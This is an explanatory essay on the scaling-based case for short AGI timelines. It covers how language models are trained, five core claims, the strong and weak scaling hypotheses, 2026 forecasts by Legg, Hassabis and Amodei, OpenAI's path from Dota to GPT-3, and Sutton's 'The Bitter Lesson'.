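# The scaling-centred worldview behind short AGI timelines

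## What the worldview claims and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. Forecasts of when it will arrive are called "timelines", and a timeline is short if it gives AGI a better than even chance of arriving within about ten years of the forecast. Many people with short timelines, including the heads of some of the largest AI laboratories, share a set of beliefs about why AI has improved and why it will keep improving. These beliefs centre on scale, meaning larger networks, more data and more computation. They spread well beyond a small circle of researchers after OpenAI announced the language model GPT-3 in May 2020.

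### How a language model is made

Most of the argument concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a long series of simple arithmetic steps governed by adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters. They start at random values, so at first the network produces gibberish.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a very large collection of text through the network. At each point, the network assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. A training algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. Recent models repeat this process across trillions of words, and nobody programs in rules of grammar or facts about geography.

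The average error of these predictions is the pretraining loss. For a single prediction, the loss in bits is −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to what came next. A probability of 1/2 gives a loss of 1 bit, and 1/256 gives a loss of 8. Gwern Branwen's essay *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes how a model's text improves as the loss falls. Blind guessing gives a loss of 8 bits per character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces lowers this to around 5, learning which words exist lowers it to 3 or 4, and learning which words tend to occur together lowers it to a little below 3. Sentences start to make sense at about 2 bits. Somewhere between 1 and 2, the text sounds human for a few sentences but then contradicts itself, for example by describing someone who was alive as dead. People predicting text in the same way have a loss of about 0.7.

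A pretrained model continues text, which is different from completing a task, so developers add a second training stage called reinforcement learning (RL). The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the successful ones more likely. In mathematics and programming, the grader can be a simple program that checks the answer. Grading a novel or a business plan requires something more subjective, such as human ratings. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, says that results on a wide variety of RL tasks rise log-linearly with the length of training, meaning that each doubling of training adds roughly the same amount. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, pointed out in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026) that no publicly known scaling law for RL supports this claim the way published curves support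 scaling in pretraining.

Developers can also improve a model's performance after training. They can let it write out long chains of reasoning before it answers, which uses test-time compute, or add agent scaffolding, which is software that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The writer Benjamin Todd predicted in March 2025 that pretraining, RL, test-time compute and scaffolding would all keep producing gains through 2028. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Todd judged that they had done so thus far.

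Training compute, a measure that comes up often, is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Branwen gives a figure of 3,640 petaflop/s-days for GPT-3. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, so the total is about 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. ARC-AGI-3, for example, places an AI agent in unfamiliar interactive environments without instructions, so the agent has to infer the goal. A score depends on the whole test set-up, not only on the model. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard software connecting the model to the test, and 99.9% with software that preserved the model's reasoning from one request to the next.

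### The five claims

Each of the five beliefs has a crude version that is easy to knock down. These are the versions a careful defender would sign.

1. General methods that use more computation win. Over the long run, simple methods that keep improving as computation grows overtake methods into which researchers have built their own knowledge of the problem. The best-known statement is "The Bitter Lesson", an essay by the RL pioneer Rich Sutton. Amodei told Patel that only about seven things matter: raw compute, the quantity of data, its quality and breadth, the length of training, an objective that can keep scaling, and a couple of techniques for keeping the arithmetic stable. New ideas still count on this view, but mostly when they help a system absorb more compute. If the claim holds, what a developer needs is one very general task to spend the compute on, and the second claim supplies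 it.

2. Good prediction amounts to intelligence. Human writing depends on logic, on cause and effect and on what people know about one another, so a model can only predict it as well as people do by handling all of that. Branwen asks how anyone could deny understanding to a model that predicted every string of text as well as a human reader. This is a claim about where the road ends. It leaves open whether an affordable model can get there, and Branwen, who called the argument "logically impeccable", also thought it felt too much like a magic trick. It supports the third claim because, if better prediction takes more understanding, each further fall in the loss should bring abilities that earlier models lacked.

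3. Missing abilities arrive as systems grow. The field's word for this is emergence: larger models show an ability that smaller models of the same kind lack. Branwen's main example is that GPT-3 could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions, although nobody had designed it to, while the much smaller GPT-2 mostly could not. Defenders need not say which ability will appear when. Branwen knew of nobody who had predicted, quantitatively, that this one would turn up where it did. What they do hold is that a failure in today's model says little about a model trained with a hundred times the compute. And if growth brings the missing abilities, the speed of growth largely settles the date, which is where the fourth claim comes in.

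4. Compute and investment keep rising. Spending need not rise for ever, only for long enough to cover the remaining distance. Branwen argued in 2020 that GPT-3 was expensive by the standards of machine learning but cheap by those of governments and large companies, which left a lot of room. Algorithmic progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability, stretches each dollar further. Forecasters often multiply the two together and call the result effective compute. But a growing input does not show how much ability it has bought, so the argument also needs a way of measuring the output.

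5. Benchmark gains show real capability. Any single test can mislead, because developers may train towards it or because it measures something narrow. The serious version of the claim rests on broad gains across many different tests, including new ones written to be hard for current models, and holds that such gains track the ability to do useful work. This claim also feeds back into the fourth. Branwen described OpenAI's strategy as a virtuous cycle, in which scaling produces powerful capabilities and these attract the money for more scaling.

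### The strong and weak scaling hypotheses

People who agree that scale matters can still disagree about what else AGI requires. Branwen's 2020 essay distinguished two positions and associated each with a company.

The strong scaling hypothesis holds that once researchers have found a scalable architecture, they can get ever more sophisticated behaviour simply by training ever larger networks on more and broader data, because such behaviour is the easiest way for a network to do well on everything at once. Branwen draws a comparison with the human brain, which looks much like a scaled-up primate brain. Branwen presents OpenAI as a lab that acted on the hypothesis, though it had neither the headcount nor the long-term funding of its main rival. In this account, OpenAI was making a startup's bet that it knew an important truth most of the field had dismissed, namely that simple learning algorithms,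 run on large and simple networks, would be enough.

Under the weak scaling hypothesis, AGI needs several components that researchers have yet to invent, and each will improve with scale once it exists. Branwen attributed this view to DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, and described its programme as rebuilding a mammalian brain module by module, with separate modules for memory, exploration and a model of the world. DeepMind also valued compute, largely because it made the right algorithms easier to find.

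Branwen was interpreting the two companies as an outsider, and took some pleasure in criticising DeepMind. The distinction has held up better than the matching of each view to a company, since Google DeepMind now builds its own large language models. "Weak" is also slightly misleading, because it need not mean "slow". Branwen guessed in 2020 that DeepMind's piecemeal route would take "another decade or two", which puts the early end of the range at 2030.

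### What "short" means in 2026

A complete timeline forecast includes an event, a date and a probability. Public forecasts often leave one of these out, and the event causes the most problems. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that the AGI era had begun, and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society noted that neither man gave a definition of AGI or a test for it.

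Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind and its chief AGI scientist, disagreed with both. According to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (2026), in *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面*, Legg thought Astra fell short even of OpenAI's own definition, a system that can do most economically valuable cognitive work. Legg had earlier helped to write *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), which proposed avoiding this kind of confusion by grading systems separately on how well they perform and how wide a range of tasks they cover, so that AGI has several levels instead of a single threshold.

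Legg's forecast distinguishes two levels of AGI. "Minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. "Full AGI" covers the whole range of human thought, including devising a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* describes the test he proposes. A system must pass every typical human task, and then teams of people with full access to its workings must spend months looking for a weak point and fail to find one. In mid-September 2026, Legg still gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028.

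Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's other well-known co-founder and now its chair, sets a higher bar for AGI, requiring the full range of human cognitive abilities. He suggests testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. In October 2026 he told the *Wall Street Journal* that he expected AGI in two to three years, but he gave no probability. Kanchwala, in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026), takes this to mean roughly 2028 or 2029. The Shanghai outlet 澎湃新闻 (2026), in *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现*, reports that his forecast shortened over the year. In April he called AGI very likely within five years, and in June he said three to five. Kanchwala warns that other outlets give different earlier figures, so it is uncertain exactly how the forecast changed, though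 these reports show clearly enough that it got shorter.

The two DeepMind founders may disagree about when AGI will arrive if they are held to a common definition, though their forecasts sound similar. Legg has said that full AGI would follow minimal AGI by three to six years. If he still thinks so, minimal AGI in 2028 would put full AGI between about 2031 and 2034. Hassabis's definition of AGI looks much closer to Legg's full AGI, and he expects it sooner than that.

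Amodei uses the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" instead of AGI for his main forecast. He introduced it in a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, to describe AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate across most relevant fields and runs as millions of copies at once. In February 2026 he told Patel he was 90% confident that such AI would arrive within ten years. He gave about 5% to outside disruption, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and about 5% to the possibility that models never fully master work whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars or writing a novel. He thinks the most likely date is much earlier than 2036. Patel introduced him as someone who thinks the goal is a few years away, and Amodei expected models to handle software engineering from end to end within one or two years.

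All three forecasts count as short. They do not describe the same machine.

### Accepting part of the set

The five claims are consistent with one another, but a person can accept some without accepting all of them. Sutton, who wrote "The Bitter Lesson", doubts that language models are the right thing to scale. Patel, who had interviewed him, paraphrased his objection as saying that a system with the true core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and custom-built practice environments to learn how to use a spreadsheet, though Patel admitted that Sutton might not put it that way. On that reading, Sutton accepts the first claim but rejects the way it is used in the other four.

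Hassabis departs from a different part of the set. He expects AGI very soon but also names abilities that current systems lack and that researchers don't yet know how to provide. He, Legg and the Google executive James Manyika took a similar position in the essay they wrote to launch the DeepMind Institute in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*, quotes them as conceding that today's systems fail at some basic tasks and adding that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon".

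That combination strikes some readers as odd. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, complains that Hassabis seems unsure whether his list of what is missing is complete, and that the problems on it have long been open. Its author suggests asking forecasters about each problem separately, such as continual learning, hierarchical planning and generating creative ideas, instead of asking one question about AGI, and guesses that most people's timelines would get longer.

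## How the view formed inside AI labs, 2016 to 2020

The idea that AI mostly needed faster computers is decades older than OpenAI. In 1998 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that AI research had stalled for 30 of its first 50 years because its hardware was too weak. He expected a $1,000 computer to reach the level of a lizard or a mouse in the 2010s and of a person in the 2020s. *The Scaling Hypothesis* counts Moravec among the connectionists, a small group who believed that large networks of simple units would become intelligent if they learned from enough experience. Branwen first looked into AI in 2004 and thought this resembled numerology. The complaint was fair at the time, because predicting when hardware would become cheap didn't show what program to run on it, and nobody then had a general learning algorithm that kept improving with more compute.

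OpenAI did not start out with this view either. In February 2016, two months after the launch, its research director Ilya Sutskever wrote to Elon Musk, a co-founder and major donor, that "we can't build AI today because we lack key ideas". He added that top people produce such ideas, and that massive computer clusters help but matter less.

The email is public because Musk later sued. OpenAI (2024) released it and others to give its side of the story, as ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil* reported. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects these and the emails from the court case. The emails are the best evidence of what OpenAI's founders believed before they knew how things would turn out, though a party to the lawsuit picked many of them. Much of the rest of the story comes from interviews Dario Amodei gave years later,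 while running a company whose strategy depends on scaling.

### What text prediction and more data had shown by 2018

In April 2017 Alec Radford, Rafal Jozefowicz and Sutskever trained a network at OpenAI to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. They found a single unit in it whose value tracked whether the reviewer liked the product, although the network had not been told which reviews were favourable. Using what the network had learned, the team beat the best earlier systems on a standard test of sentiment in film reviews. This was evidence that a network trained only to predict characters can learn about more than characters, although a sceptic could object that sentiment is usually clear from the wording of a product review.

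Radford's next model, GPT-1, came out in June 2018. It used the Transformer, an architecture Google researchers had published the year before. It had about 100 million parameters and, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), 12 layers. OpenAI pretrained it on about 7,000 self-published novels, then fine-tuned it by continuing its training on labelled examples of a particular task. With small adjustments, the same pretrained network set new records on 9 of the 12 language tasks OpenAI tried. Until then, researchers had usually designed a separate system for each task.

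Amodei says this was the result that convinced him. In a 2023 interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, he told Patel that a good language model then seemed to be "halfway to everywhere". But each new task still required thousands of labelled examples, sometimes hundreds of thousands, whereas a person needs a sentence of instructions and perhaps a demonstration.

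Meanwhile a group at Baidu, the Chinese search company, had measured how much models improve with more data. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) trained leading models for machine translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. They trained each on a small slice of its data, then on slices that roughly doubled in size, and searched for the best model size at each step. They tested all the models for a domain on the same examples, which were kept out of training. The experiments used about 50 years of GPU time (GPUs are the graphics chips on which researchers train neural networks).

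In all four domains the error followed a power law:

ε(*m*) = α*m*^β

Here *m* is the amount of training data, α is a constant, and β is a negative number that sets how steeply the error falls. For translation β was about −0.128, so halving the error takes about 225 times as much data. Across the domains β ran from −0.07 to −0.35, which means that halving the error takes from about 20,000 times as much data down to about 7 times. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but did not make it steeper.

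Four different problems gave curves of the same shape, and anyone who attributed deep learning's successes to a lucky match between method and problem now had to explain why. But the curves measured average error and did not show which abilities a lower error would bring. They were also extremely expensive to follow very far, and Hestness and colleagues expected each to flatten eventually at a level of error that no amount of data could remove.

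### The Big Blob of Compute

Amodei had seen similar curves earlier, also at Baidu. He had come from another field, and his job was to build the best speech recogniser he could with plenty of data and GPUs, so he did not need to invent a method to make his name. He told Patel that he tried the simplest things, such as adding layers, training for longer and adding data, and saw the same steady improvement each time. He called this beginner's luck. His recollection has some published support. Hestness and colleagues cite a 2016 paper by his group in which a speech model of fixed size improved along a power law as its training data grew.

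At first Amodei assumed the pattern was peculiar to speech. Then he met Sutskever, who told him that the models "just want to learn", and he says he saw the same pattern in games and robotics over the next few years. He wrote the idea up at OpenAI in an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It contained the seven factors that he listed for Patel in 2026, including raw compute, broad data and an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or earning reward for reaching a goal. The last two factors, normalisation and conditioning, keep the numbers passing through the network within a workable range, so that training stays stable as the network grows. He says cleverness and new methods mattered very little by comparison. He was writing about AI in general, at a time when language models were one project among many, alongside robotics, game-playing and attempts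 to tackle reasoning as a separate problem.

The hypothesis's name overstates the role of compute, which accounts for one or two of the seven items. The requirements of broad data and a scalable objective make the hypothesis hard to refute, because if a large model disappoints, a defender can always blame narrow data or the wrong objective. The document's date is uncertain. Amodei puts it in 2017 but also says GPT-1 "had just come out", which would make it mid-2018. Either way, it came before Rich Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson", which makes much the same argument.

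### Dota and the price of experiments

By the summer of 2017 Sutskever had changed his mind about the value of large clusters. In June he wrote to Musk that 95% of progress comes from being able to run big experiments quickly. Previously, a large cluster let a lab run many experiments at once, but he thought this wasn't a big advantage, so universities could compete with Google. Now researchers could combine hundreds of GPUs to run one experiment 100 times larger than a single machine could handle.

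In 2017 OpenAI was training agents to play Dota 2, a video game for two teams of five. It used self-play, in which an agent improves by playing against copies of itself. Each experiment took over 1,000 processor cores, even for the simplified one-against-one game with very small networks. In July Sutskever reported that the bot had beaten OpenAI's best human tester and that each further day of training made it stronger, though people could still trip it up by "playing weirdly". On 11 August the bot beat the world's best players one against one. In April 2019 OpenAI's team of five agents beat the reigning world champions at the full game.

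Dota players act on incomplete information, and a match involves thousands of decisions. Many researchers thought such games would require new methods for long-term planning, but OpenAI trained a strong bot with a simple learning algorithm and a great deal of practice. A sceptic could still point out that a game provides unlimited practice and a clear winner, while most human work provides neither. Shivon Zilis, who kept Musk informed about the lab, told him in April 2018 that the bot's rapid improvement was making people at OpenAI worry that AGI would come sooner than they had thought.

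Sutskever set out his new position in a July 2017 memo that compared computers to particle accelerators. He argued that no amount of cleverness reveals how the universe works if the accelerator is too small, and that slow computers might explain every past failure in AI. But he also wrote that OpenAI was "still missing several key ideas", including how to build curious systems and how to get a system to use what it learned about one thing to learn another. He thought researchers would find the right algorithms if they had enough hardware for the experiments.

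That is much closer to the weak scaling hypothesis than to the strong one, and close to the view Branwen later attributed to DeepMind. The favoured route was self-play among competing agents rather than language. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, called it OpenAI's "credible path" in January 2018. Confident claims in these documents are also not always reliable. Sutskever promised in the same memo that OpenAI would "completely solve" adversarial examples, images altered slightly to fool a classifier, by the end of the following month, but it did not.

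Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who had left to run AI at Tesla, wrote to Musk on 31 January 2018 that he strongly suspected compute would be necessary for AGI "and possibly even sufficient". He argued that the core algorithms had barely changed since the 1990s and that anyone could quickly copy a new one from a paper.

In May 2018 Amodei and his colleague Danny Hernandez quantified the trend in a post called "AI and Compute". They estimated that the number of operations used in the largest training runs had doubled about every three and a half months since 2012, growing more than 300,000-fold. This made it harder to credit the celebrated results of those six years to new ideas alone. But the post did not measure how much each extra operation improved results, and growth that fast would soon become unaffordable. The largest run on their chart was AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that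 DeepMind introduced in October 2017, at about 1,860 petaflop/s-days. At the same rate of growth, a record run in May 2020 would have used several hundred times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero, but GPT-3 used only about twice as much.

### How the need for compute changed OpenAI

OpenAI's founders had set it up as a non-profit, and it was short of money for this plan. According to Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024), OpenAI raised under $45 million from Musk and over $90 million from other donors. It had 600 GPUs, while Sutskever estimated in the July 2017 memo that Google Brain, Google's main AI research group, had about 100,000.

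OpenAI wrote in 2024 that it had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take billions of dollars a year. Emails from that year partly support this. Sutskever's immediate request was for only 5,000 GPUs, at most $12 million in equipment, but he expected hardware spending to grow exponentially each year and thought that AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware". About a week later, Brockman proposed that OpenAI remain a research non-profit until the end of 2017, become a for-profit working on AI and hardware in 2018, and at some point turn into a government project, a step whose date he marked with two question marks.

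Negotiations with Musk over the for-profit collapsed in September. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* says the company refused to give him full control. Musk wrote at the time that he would stop funding OpenAI unless the others firmly committed to staying, since otherwise he was a fool paying for them to create a startup. The founders were thinking about money as well as compute. Sutskever and Brockman admitted in an email that they had let the thought of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* also quotes a note Brockman wrote that year, in which he doubted that they could honestly claim to be committed to the non-profit.

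Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant without a dramatic change at 0%, and added that it needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". In March 2019 OpenAI created OpenAI LP, a company that the non-profit controlled. The first investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. Sam Altman, its chief executive, explained in a draft of the announcement that compute investment across the field was growing exponentially, that OpenAI would need many billions of dollars, and that it had not been able to raise that much as a non-profit. The parties disagree about control and motive, but the contemporary documents and later accounts agree that the plan called for more compute than donors would buy.

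Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic创始人的“抽象”B面* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by the technology publication The Information, the deal took several months longer because Amodei's safety team feared that GPT-3, which OpenAI had not yet begun to train, might reach AGI. The report draws on investors and current and former employees, so it calls for some caution. If the account is true, people close to the work took scaling seriously enough to fear the next model.

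### GPT-2 and the breadth of its text

Language was still a side interest for OpenAI's leaders at the end of 2018. When Altman updated Musk that December, he began with Dota and robot hands, then mentioned "fast progress on language". He hoped for short stories and a good dialogue bot within a year. OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019.

GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters. For the announcement, researchers wrote the opening of a news story about the discovery of unicorns in the Andes, and GPT-2 continued it with a named biologist, quotations and a theory of the animals' origin, but gave the unicorns four horns. 凤凰网's *阿莫迪：AI领路人* (2026) describes the press alarm that followed, and how the model repeated itself, drifted off topic and described fires burning under water. OpenAI initially withheld the largest version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce false stories.

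GPT-2's more important result, which got less attention, was that it could attempt translation, summarisation and question answering without fine-tuning, using only the text in its prompt. Amodei attributes this to its training data. He told Patel that earlier language models were trained on narrow collections of text, and GPT-1 on fiction. OpenAI measured how well such models predicted other kinds of writing and found that getting better at fiction did not help much elsewhere. The models began to generalise only when the team trained them on a broad sample of the internet, which for GPT-2 meant pages that Reddit users had linked to. Amodei remembers giving the model a list of house sizes and prices, which it continued by in effect fitting a line through the points. It did this badly, but it had not been trained for the task.

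The explanation is plausible, but GPT-2 was also about 15 times the size of GPT-1, so comparing them cannot separate the effect of broader training text from that of size. OpenAI's own tests suggest that both were needed. Radford and his colleagues trained a version about as large as GPT-1 on the same text as the full GPT-2, and it correctly answered no more than 1% of a test set of questions that people had typed into Google. The full model answered about 4%.

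A score of 4% is low, and a sceptic in 2019 could reasonably have said that GPT-2 wrote fluently but did little else well. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation about a passage, it scored 55 out of 100, which by 2020 was more than 35 points behind the best fine-tuned systems. But the sceptic couldn't easily have explained why a model trained only to continue web pages scored anything on these tests, or why larger models scored higher.

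Amodei was undecided. He recalls that when he "first saw the scaling back in 2019", he gave the idea about a 50% chance and thought this was far more than anyone else would have given it. In 2023 he said he had formed his view of scaling between 2014 and 2017, but in a 2025 interview, the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he dated the recognition to 2019 and 2020. The hunch probably came first and the measurements later. By 2019, he said, his group was charting trends on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train and forecasting that the trends would hold for models costing billions. OpenAI's leaders broadly agreed, but many others at the company did not.

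### GPT-3

Early in 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published scaling laws showing that a language model's loss falls smoothly as compute, data and parameters grow. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) tested whether GPT-2's weak ability to take on new tasks would grow in the same way. They made the model much larger and kept the method mostly the same.

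| Model | Announced | Parameters | Training text | Usual way to give it a new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1 | June 2018 | about 0.1 billion | about 7,000 novels | further training on labelled examples |
| GPT-2 | February 2019 | 1.5 billion | 40 GB of web pages | a prompt, with weak results |
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 175 billion | 570 GB, mostly from the web | a prompt with up to 100 examples |

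GPT-3 processed 300 billion tokens, or pieces of text, according to *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Branwen estimated that training it cost roughly $5 million. Brown and colleagues also trained seven smaller versions, from 125 million parameters to 13 billion. The eight models had the same design and differed mainly in size, so comparing them showed the effect of size much more clearly than comparing GPT-1 with GPT-2.

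"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) tested each model in three ways. The zero-shot prompt contained only an instruction, the one-shot prompt added a worked example, and the few-shot prompt included as many examples as would fit in the context window, usually 10 to 100. The model's parameters stayed fixed throughout, so anything it picked up about the task during testing came from the prompt.

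The largest GPT-3 model answered 64.3% of questions on the TriviaQA quiz correctly with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with several. The last figure matched or beat every fine-tuned system that also had to answer without looking anything up. On CoQA, GPT-3 scored 81.5 with no examples and 85.0 with several, compared with 55 for GPT-2.

Larger models gained more from examples in the prompt. The average score across 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size when the prompt contained no examples, and faster when it contained a few. Arithmetic was the most striking case. With examples, the 13-billion-parameter model got two-digit additions right only about half the time, while the 175-billion-parameter model got all of them right.

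This refuted the prediction that returns would fade as models grew. Branwen had expected a smaller model and had suspected, from other large models of the time, that returns were already starting to fade. They were not, and Branwen conceded that the advocates of scaling had been right. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) summarises a discussion whose participants found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

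Other objections remained. One was that GPT-3 might have seen the test questions on the web, so Brown and colleagues searched its training text for them. They found little effect on most benchmarks and marked or withheld the results where they suspected one. The model still did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another, and it trailed fine-tuned systems on SuperGLUE and SQuAD2, two well-known language tests, according to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021). A deeper question was whether GPT-3 used the examples in its prompt to learn a task on the spot or to recognise one it had met in training, and Brown and colleagues deliberately left this open.

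Even Amodei was unsure after GPT-3 whether to keep scaling up pretraining. The model seemed to him to have already captured the essence of language, and he told Patel that he wondered in 2020 whether adding RL would be more efficient. He was surprised by how much further pretraining went.

### Why the richer labs did not make the same bet

Google had far more compute than OpenAI, and its researchers had invented the Transformer. They were also interested in larger models, and in 2019 they trained T5, a language model with 11 billion parameters, seven times as many as GPT-2. It is puzzling that nobody there went on to spend a few million dollars on something like GPT-3.

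Branwen thought Google Brain was too practical and built very large models mainly when it saw a use for them in a product such as Google Translate. DeepMind was following its module-by-module plan, and it thought that building a system as capable as a rat would be most of the work of building one as capable as a person. It would use a lot of compute once it had a method that scaled, as it did with its Go and StarCraft programs, but a text predictor was not on its list of modules. It also had Google's money, so it didn't need to take risks. OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it would be little worse off if scaling failed.

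The two camps were less distinct than this contrast suggests. Shane Legg of DeepMind is on Branwen's own list of people who saw the importance of scale early, and OpenAI's leaders spent 2017 and 2018 talking about missing ideas, self-play and robot hands. The emails do support the part about incentives. In a 2017 memo, Sutskever, of rival lab OpenAI, estimated that DeepMind limited its researchers to 50 GPUs each for exploratory work and rented 5,000 from Google Brain for its Go program, which is how a lab shares out compute if it expects progress from many separate ideas.

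Amodei explained to Patel that most researchers were trying to solve the problem in front of them, and that a roboticist who lacks data concludes that scaling doesn't work for robots. Amodei happened to be comparing the same curve across problems, and he says his obsession with it may have been random.

The results did not immediately persuade the other labs. In late October 2020, 152 days after GPT-3 appeared, Branwen found that no other lab had trained a model that came close to it. The largest rival of the same type was still Microsoft's Turing-NLG, which had 17 billion parameters and predated GPT-3.

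## The bitter lesson: general methods that use more computation

The best-known argument for relying on computation is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short blog post by Rich Sutton, who worked at DeepMind and taught at the University of Alberta. Looking back over 70 years of AI research, Sutton concluded that general methods that make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". The post doesn't mention AGI or language models, or predict when anything will happen. Many people have since used it to justify building ever larger language models, which Sutton thinks is a mistake.

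### The argument

Sutton's reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Computation gets exponentially cheaper. Over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project, researchers can afford massively more of it.
2. Researchers like to build what they know about a problem into their systems. This always helps at first, and they find it satisfying.
3. In the long run such systems stop improving, and they can even hold up further progress.
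4. Search and learning keep improving as computation grows. Search means working through possible moves or answers to see where each leads, and learning means adjusting a system in response to data or experience.

So, in the long run, search and learning overtake methods that depend on human knowledge.

Sutton expects hand-built systems to stall, partly for practical reasons. Building them takes time away from general methods, people become attached to their own approach, and built-in knowledge makes a system harder to scale. He also thinks the world is endlessly complex, so whatever researchers write down about space, objects or symmetry will never be enough.

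The argument has a gap, because cheap computation doesn't help until somebody knows how to use it. Sutton half acknowledges this when he writes that in speech recognition computation became available "and a means was found to put it to good use", but he does not explain how people find the means or how long it takes.

Sutton's premise also concerns the falling price of computation, whereas the AI labs have relied heavily on spending more. The computation used in the training runs charted in OpenAI's "AI and Compute" grew far faster than chips got cheaper. Everyone gets more computation for the same money when prices fall, but growth beyond that requires someone to keep approving larger budgets.

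### Chess, Go, speech and vision

Most computer-chess researchers before 1997 wanted programs that used a human understanding of the game. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov that year, relied on searching far ahead, using 480 custom chips to examine about 200 million positions a second. But a search program still has to evaluate the positions it reaches, and Deep Blue used a great deal of chess knowledge to do this. The physicist Michael Nielsen, in rough notes on Sutton's essay, points out that it scored positions on about 8,000 features, many of them based on experts' analysis of games its predecessors had lost. One rule covered the value of a rook behind a pawn that can capture an enemy pawn, and Deep Blue's builders considered it critical in the second game against Kasparov.

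Nielsen calls Deep Blue a hybrid, which seems fairer than Sutton's description. Chess became a clean example of the bitter lesson only about 20 years later, when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game from the rules alone by playing against itself. Nielsen guesses, admittedly without evidence, that the same approach would have lost badly to Deep Blue in 1997.

Go programmers put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge and special features of the game. AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016, combined search with networks that had first learned to imitate expert moves and then improved through self-play. DeepMind then trained a new version, AlphaGo Zero, without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues report in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* that it started with random moves, overtook the 2016 version after 36 hours of training,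 and beat it by 100 games to 0 after 72 hours.

DeepMind also ran something close to a controlled test of Sutton's claim by training a second network, with the same architecture as AlphaGo Zero's, to predict the moves of human experts. This network was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-taught AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training.

Some of their other results suggest that human ingenuity also matters. A better network architecture improved AlphaGo by over 600 points on the Elo scale, and merging two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 600-point lead wins about 97% of the time. AlphaGo Zero also played on 4 of Google's TPU chips, while the 2016 version had used 48. David Silver, who led the work, took this reduction to show that "algorithms matter much more" than people assume, according to Smithsonian Magazine's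 *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help*. But the reduction was in the chips used for play, and AlphaGo Zero's training run was the largest on OpenAI's chart.

In 1971 a study group under the AI pioneer Allen Newell recommended building many more sources of knowledge into speech recognition systems, on six levels from raw sound up to meaning. Hearsay, a system at Carnegie Mellon University, had a separate module for each area of expertise. Dragon, developed there in 1974, treated speech as a hidden Markov process, in which a chain of unseen states produces the sounds. Researchers estimate the probabilities from recordings. Dragon's successor, Harpy, kept the most promising guesses at a sentence and dropped the rest, a technique called beam search. Spicer (2021), in *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More*, credits this technique with winning a challenge from the US defence research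 agency DARPA to recognise 1,000 words by 1976. Neural networks came later and by 2017 had an error rate of about 5%, similar to a person's.

Some of the older knowledge survived, though. Huang, Baker and Reddy explain in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* that the later systems represented each of Newell's levels as a hidden Markov process and nested these processes inside one another. Researchers no longer wrote the rules, but they still chose the levels.

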